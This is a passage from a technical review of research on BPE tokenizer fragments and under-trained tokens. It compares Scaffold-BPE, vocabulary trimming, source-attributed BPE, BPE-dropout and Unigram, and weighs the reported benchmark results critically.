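Scaffold-BPE scored higher on every test in every row. The largest model also improved from 15.6% to 18.9% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Scaffold-BPE fits slightly more text into the same number of tokens, so Lian and colleagues repeated the smallest comparison with exactly the same text, and the gain was still 1.2 points.

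This is the best evidence that a model can benefit from a vocabulary without fragments, but it is much weaker evidence that fragments cause errors when they appear. The tests consist of ordinary English, where fragments seldom stand alone, so misread fragments can explain very few of the wrong answers. The improvement more likely comes from better use of the freed places in the vocabulary, since the tokens that filled them were on average 76% more frequent than the fragments they replaced.

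Even so, the gains look large for such a small change. The average token covered 3.889 bytes instead of 3.879, so the token sequences were almost the same. Lian and colleagues attribute the improvement to more balanced token frequencies, but the entropy of those frequencies rose only from 11.238 to 11.244 bits. They report p-values below 0.01 for all the comparisons but don't mention repeated training runs when describing the test. Several runs with different random starting values would make the result more convincing.

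### Trimming rare tokens after building the vocabulary

An older and simpler practice is to build the full vocabulary, count how often each token occurs in the training text, and split every token below a minimum count. Machine-translation guides recommended this for years without a controlled test. Cognetta, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test on German-to-English translation in *An Analysis of BPE Vocabulary Trimming in Neural Machine Translation*, averaging three training runs for each setting.

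They started from the vocabulary sizes that worked best, about 6,000 entries for each language, and tried sixteen combinations of minimum counts. BLEU fell in fourteen of them. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.07 to a loss of 0.66 in their table of results, though their text gives the largest loss as 0.46. When they started from vocabularies of 10,000 entries, all nine trimmed models improved, by up to 0.37, but none reached the score of the best untrimmed model.

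They conclude that, in general, trimming doesn't improve translation and can make it considerably worse. They base this on ten groups of experiments, including one on sentences with rare tokens and one that removed rare tokens only if they were part of longer ones.

These results don't contradict the gains from Scaffold-BPE, because trimming doesn't refill the vocabulary places it frees. The strictest setting cut the two vocabularies from 6,000 entries to 2,900 and 2,300 and lengthened the encoded text by 13% and 16%. It removed far more than fragments. If fragments seriously harmed translation, removing them might have outweighed these drawbacks, but the experiment can't rule out a small benefit.

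### Strings that come from one source

Program code has many tokens that are rare for another reason. *From Where Words Come* examined the 2% of tokens that looked most under-trained in each of three code models. In StarCoder2, 44% of them were full or partial names of variables and functions. In Qwen2.5 Coder and CodeGemma, which have larger vocabularies, most of these tokens were words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

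When BPE builds a token for a long name from a single project, it also creates tokens for fragments of that name. Many of the intermediate tokens BPE made while building StarCoder2's long "Lorem ipsum" token look under-trained too. The study therefore proposes preventing BPE from building such names. Its method, source-attributed BPE, counts the repositories (separate software projects) and programming languages in which each pair of tokens occurs, and uses these counts in two ways.

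The simpler way is to skip any merge whose pair occurs in too few repositories or languages. A longer token can't occur in more repositories than its parts do, so skipping one merge also prevents every longer token that depends on it.

The other way changes which pair BPE merges next. Instead of the pair with the highest frequency $F$, the program takes the pair with the highest value of, for example,

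$$F \cdot \log R \cdot L$$

where $R$ is the number of repositories and $L$ the number of languages. A pair that occurs in only one repository scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so BPE won't choose it however frequent it is. A variant with $\log(R+1)$ is much more lenient. Ignoring $L$, a pair that occurs 10,000 times in one repository scores about 6,900 under this variant and beats a pair that occurs 1,000 times across 100 repositories, which scores about 4,600.

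To test the effect, the researchers built vocabularies of 32,768 entries from code in 18 languages. For each vocabulary, they trained a model of 100 million parameters on 15.7 billion tokens. They then ran Land and Bartolo's repetition test on the 646 most suspicious tokens in each model.

| How BPE chooses merges | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|
| Frequency only (ordinary BPE) | 640 |
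| Frequency × log(repositories + 1) | 202 |
| Frequency × languages | 151 |
| Frequency × log(repositories) | 72 |
| Frequency, skipping pairs found in fewer than 4 languages | 52 |
| Frequency × log(repositories) × languages | 44 |

The best rule reduced the count by 93%. The true reduction may be larger, because the test of the ordinary model stopped after 646 tokens, 640 of which failed, and tokens further down the list would probably have failed too.

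With the best rule, more of the vocabulary also appeared in repositories created after the training data. There, 31,567 tokens occurred at least once, compared with 29,240 with ordinary BPE. Removing the 2,000 most suspicious tokens from the ordinary vocabulary didn't make encoded text any longer, so those tokens weren't useful for compression.

The method is much less effective against fragments of common words. In the ordinary model, "perty", "verride" and "urrent" looked under-trained even though they occur in many repositories, as pieces of the common programming words "property", "override" and "current". A rule that favours widespread strings gives no basis for rejecting them. Once the source-specific names are gone, such fragments make up most of the remaining failures. Examples from the best model include "scriptors" (from "descriptors"), "trieve" (from "retrieve") and "OOLEAN" (from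 "BOOLEAN").

Fragments and source-specific strings are therefore separate problems, and in this experiment the source-specific strings caused most of the failures. The 44 remaining failures are 0.13% of the vocabulary. If only 2% of the vocabulary, about 650 tokens, were fragments, fewer than 7% of those fragments would have failed. This is an estimate because the study didn't count its fragments and tested only the most suspicious tokens.

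Picky BPE did slightly worse than ordinary BPE on the same code. New repositories used 28,673 of its tokens, which covered 3.61 bytes each on average, compared with 3.62 for ordinary BPE. Perhaps the vocabulary slots freed by removing fragments went to more names from single projects. The study suggests combining the two methods but doesn't report testing the combination.

### Showing the model its fragments

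A model could also learn to handle fragments if they appeared more often in its training text. BPE-dropout makes them more frequent by randomly skipping some merges each time the tokenizer encodes training text. The vocabulary stays the same, and the tokenizer applies all merges when the trained model is used.

If the tokenizer skips the merge of " practition" and "er", the model receives these two tokens instead of " practitioner". With one merge in ten skipped, up to 2,459 of the 24,588 normal occurrences of the two words would be split into the fragment and its proper ending. The actual number would be lower, because the tokenizer might also skip one of the merges that build the fragment, but it would still be far more than 13. The model would also learn the pair of tokens, which never appears in ordinary training. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*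 (2024) accordingly predicts that dropout will help with prompts that end inside a token.

The original paper, *BPE-Dropout* (2019), reports that with dropout, frequent strings appeared as separate tokens more often, and that the models represented rare tokens better and handled misspelled input better. These results are close to what we would expect if the argument about fragments is right, but they come from translation models. Dropout also changes how every word is split during training, so the improvement with misspellings may have little to do with fragments.

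Lian and colleagues tested dropout with both ordinary BPE and Scaffold-BPE. With ordinary BPE, dropout raised BLEU by 0.19 for English-to-German translation and 0.24 for English-to-French. With Scaffold-BPE, it raised both scores by only 0.02. The two methods may correct some of the same weakness, though differences this small could also be due to chance.

Results for language models are limited. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) tested dropout in models with little training data, as is common for smaller languages. Models typically did better with dropout in both pretraining and fine-tuning than with dropout only in fine-tuning or none at all. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) applied dropout in further training of existing large models. Moderate rates helped, but high rates hurt, apparently because they made the text too different from what the models had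 first learned.

There seems to be no published comparison of large models trained from the start with and without dropout. The closest case is DeepSeek's random splitting of punctuation tokens. Dropout can create examples of a fragment only from text that contains the longer token, so it can do little for the pieces of a username that rarely appears in the training text.

### The comparison of BPE with Unigram

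In 2020 Bostrom and Durrett, whose paper popularised the term "junk" tokens, tested whether another method worked better than BPE. They trained two English and two Japanese models on Wikipedia. For each language, one model used BPE and the other used Unigram, which leaves no intermediate tokens behind. They then trained each model further on particular tasks.

| Task | BPE | Unigram |
|---|---|---|
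| English question answering (SQuAD, F1) | 88.2 | 89.3 |
| English inference (MNLI, accuracy) | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| English name recognition (CoNLL, F1) | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| Japanese question answering (TyDi QA, F1) | 42.1 | 54.4 |

F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Unigram did better on every task, but having fewer junk tokens is only one possible reason. Its tokens also matched meaningful parts of words more closely, and in Japanese, which has no spaces, the two methods can place the start of a word differently. Bostrom and Durrett pretrained each of the four models only once, so chance could explain part of the difference.

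Unigram produces no fragments, but later work has found disadvantages. In Chizhov and colleagues' English and German vocabularies, it needed 12% to 14% more tokens than BPE for the same text. For program code, *From Where Words Come* reports that new repositories left 24% of a Unigram vocabulary unused, compared with 11% of a BPE one. More than 5,000 of the Unigram entries were single Chinese characters or emoji.

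### Saving space or preventing errors

Fragments take up a modest share of a model's parameters. Sun and colleagues estimate that if 10% of a vocabulary were useless, it would waste 2.6% of the parameters in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.5% in one with 32 billion. They count 4,784 fragments among the plain-ASCII entries in Qwen's vocabulary, which is about 3% of the whole vocabulary, so removing these would save about a third of those amounts.

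Sun and colleagues also ran the most direct test of errors, although they removed the fragments from finished models without retraining. They altered 10,000 questions, for example by misspelling a word, so that each contained a fragment. The clean scores below are calculated from the scores on the altered questions and the losses they report.

| Model | F1, clean questions | F1, altered questions | Loss |
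|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.44 | 79.66 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-8B without fragments | 80.98 | 80.16 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.10 | 83.12 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-32B without fragments | 83.59 | 83.30 | 0.29 |

Removing the fragments raised scores on the altered questions by only 0.50 points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.18 points in the larger one. Sun and colleagues emphasise the smaller losses, but about half of that reduction in the 8-billion-parameter model, and about three quarters in the larger one, comes from lower scores on the clean questions. Fragments therefore seem to cause only a few errors in misspelled text.

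Serious failures can have little effect on an average, however. A gain of half a point over 10,000 questions could mean that thousands of answers became slightly better, or that 50 completely wrong answers became right. Sun and colleagues don't report which. If the 50 wrong answers included invented facts or endless repetition, fixing them would matter more than the small change in the average suggests.

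Ordinary benchmarks are even less likely to reveal such failures. Tang and colleagues found a failing token of any kind in only 1.9% of questions, so a perfect repair would add at most 1.9 points, even if the token had caused a wrong answer every time. On a test with 1,000 questions, a score around 60% has a standard error of 1.5 points. A repair that fixed only the fragments would add too little for such a test to detect.

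Small models can make the effects of fragments look larger or smaller than they are in large models. At the rate found in GPT-2's data, " practition" would occur only about 22 times in 15.7 billion tokens, far fewer times than in a large model's training text. Models trained on little text may therefore exaggerate how badly large models learn their fragments. But a model with 100 million parameters makes so many mistakes on ordinary text that an invented answer would hardly stand out. *From Where Words Come* omits standard coding tests because its models were too small for them.

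A small vocabulary can also hide any benefit from removing fragments. Chizhov and colleagues used only 8,192 entries in their main translation tests so that every token would receive enough training, which left little harm for Picky BPE to prevent. Neither they nor Lian and colleagues report how their models handled misspelled or broken words, where a benefit should be easiest to see.
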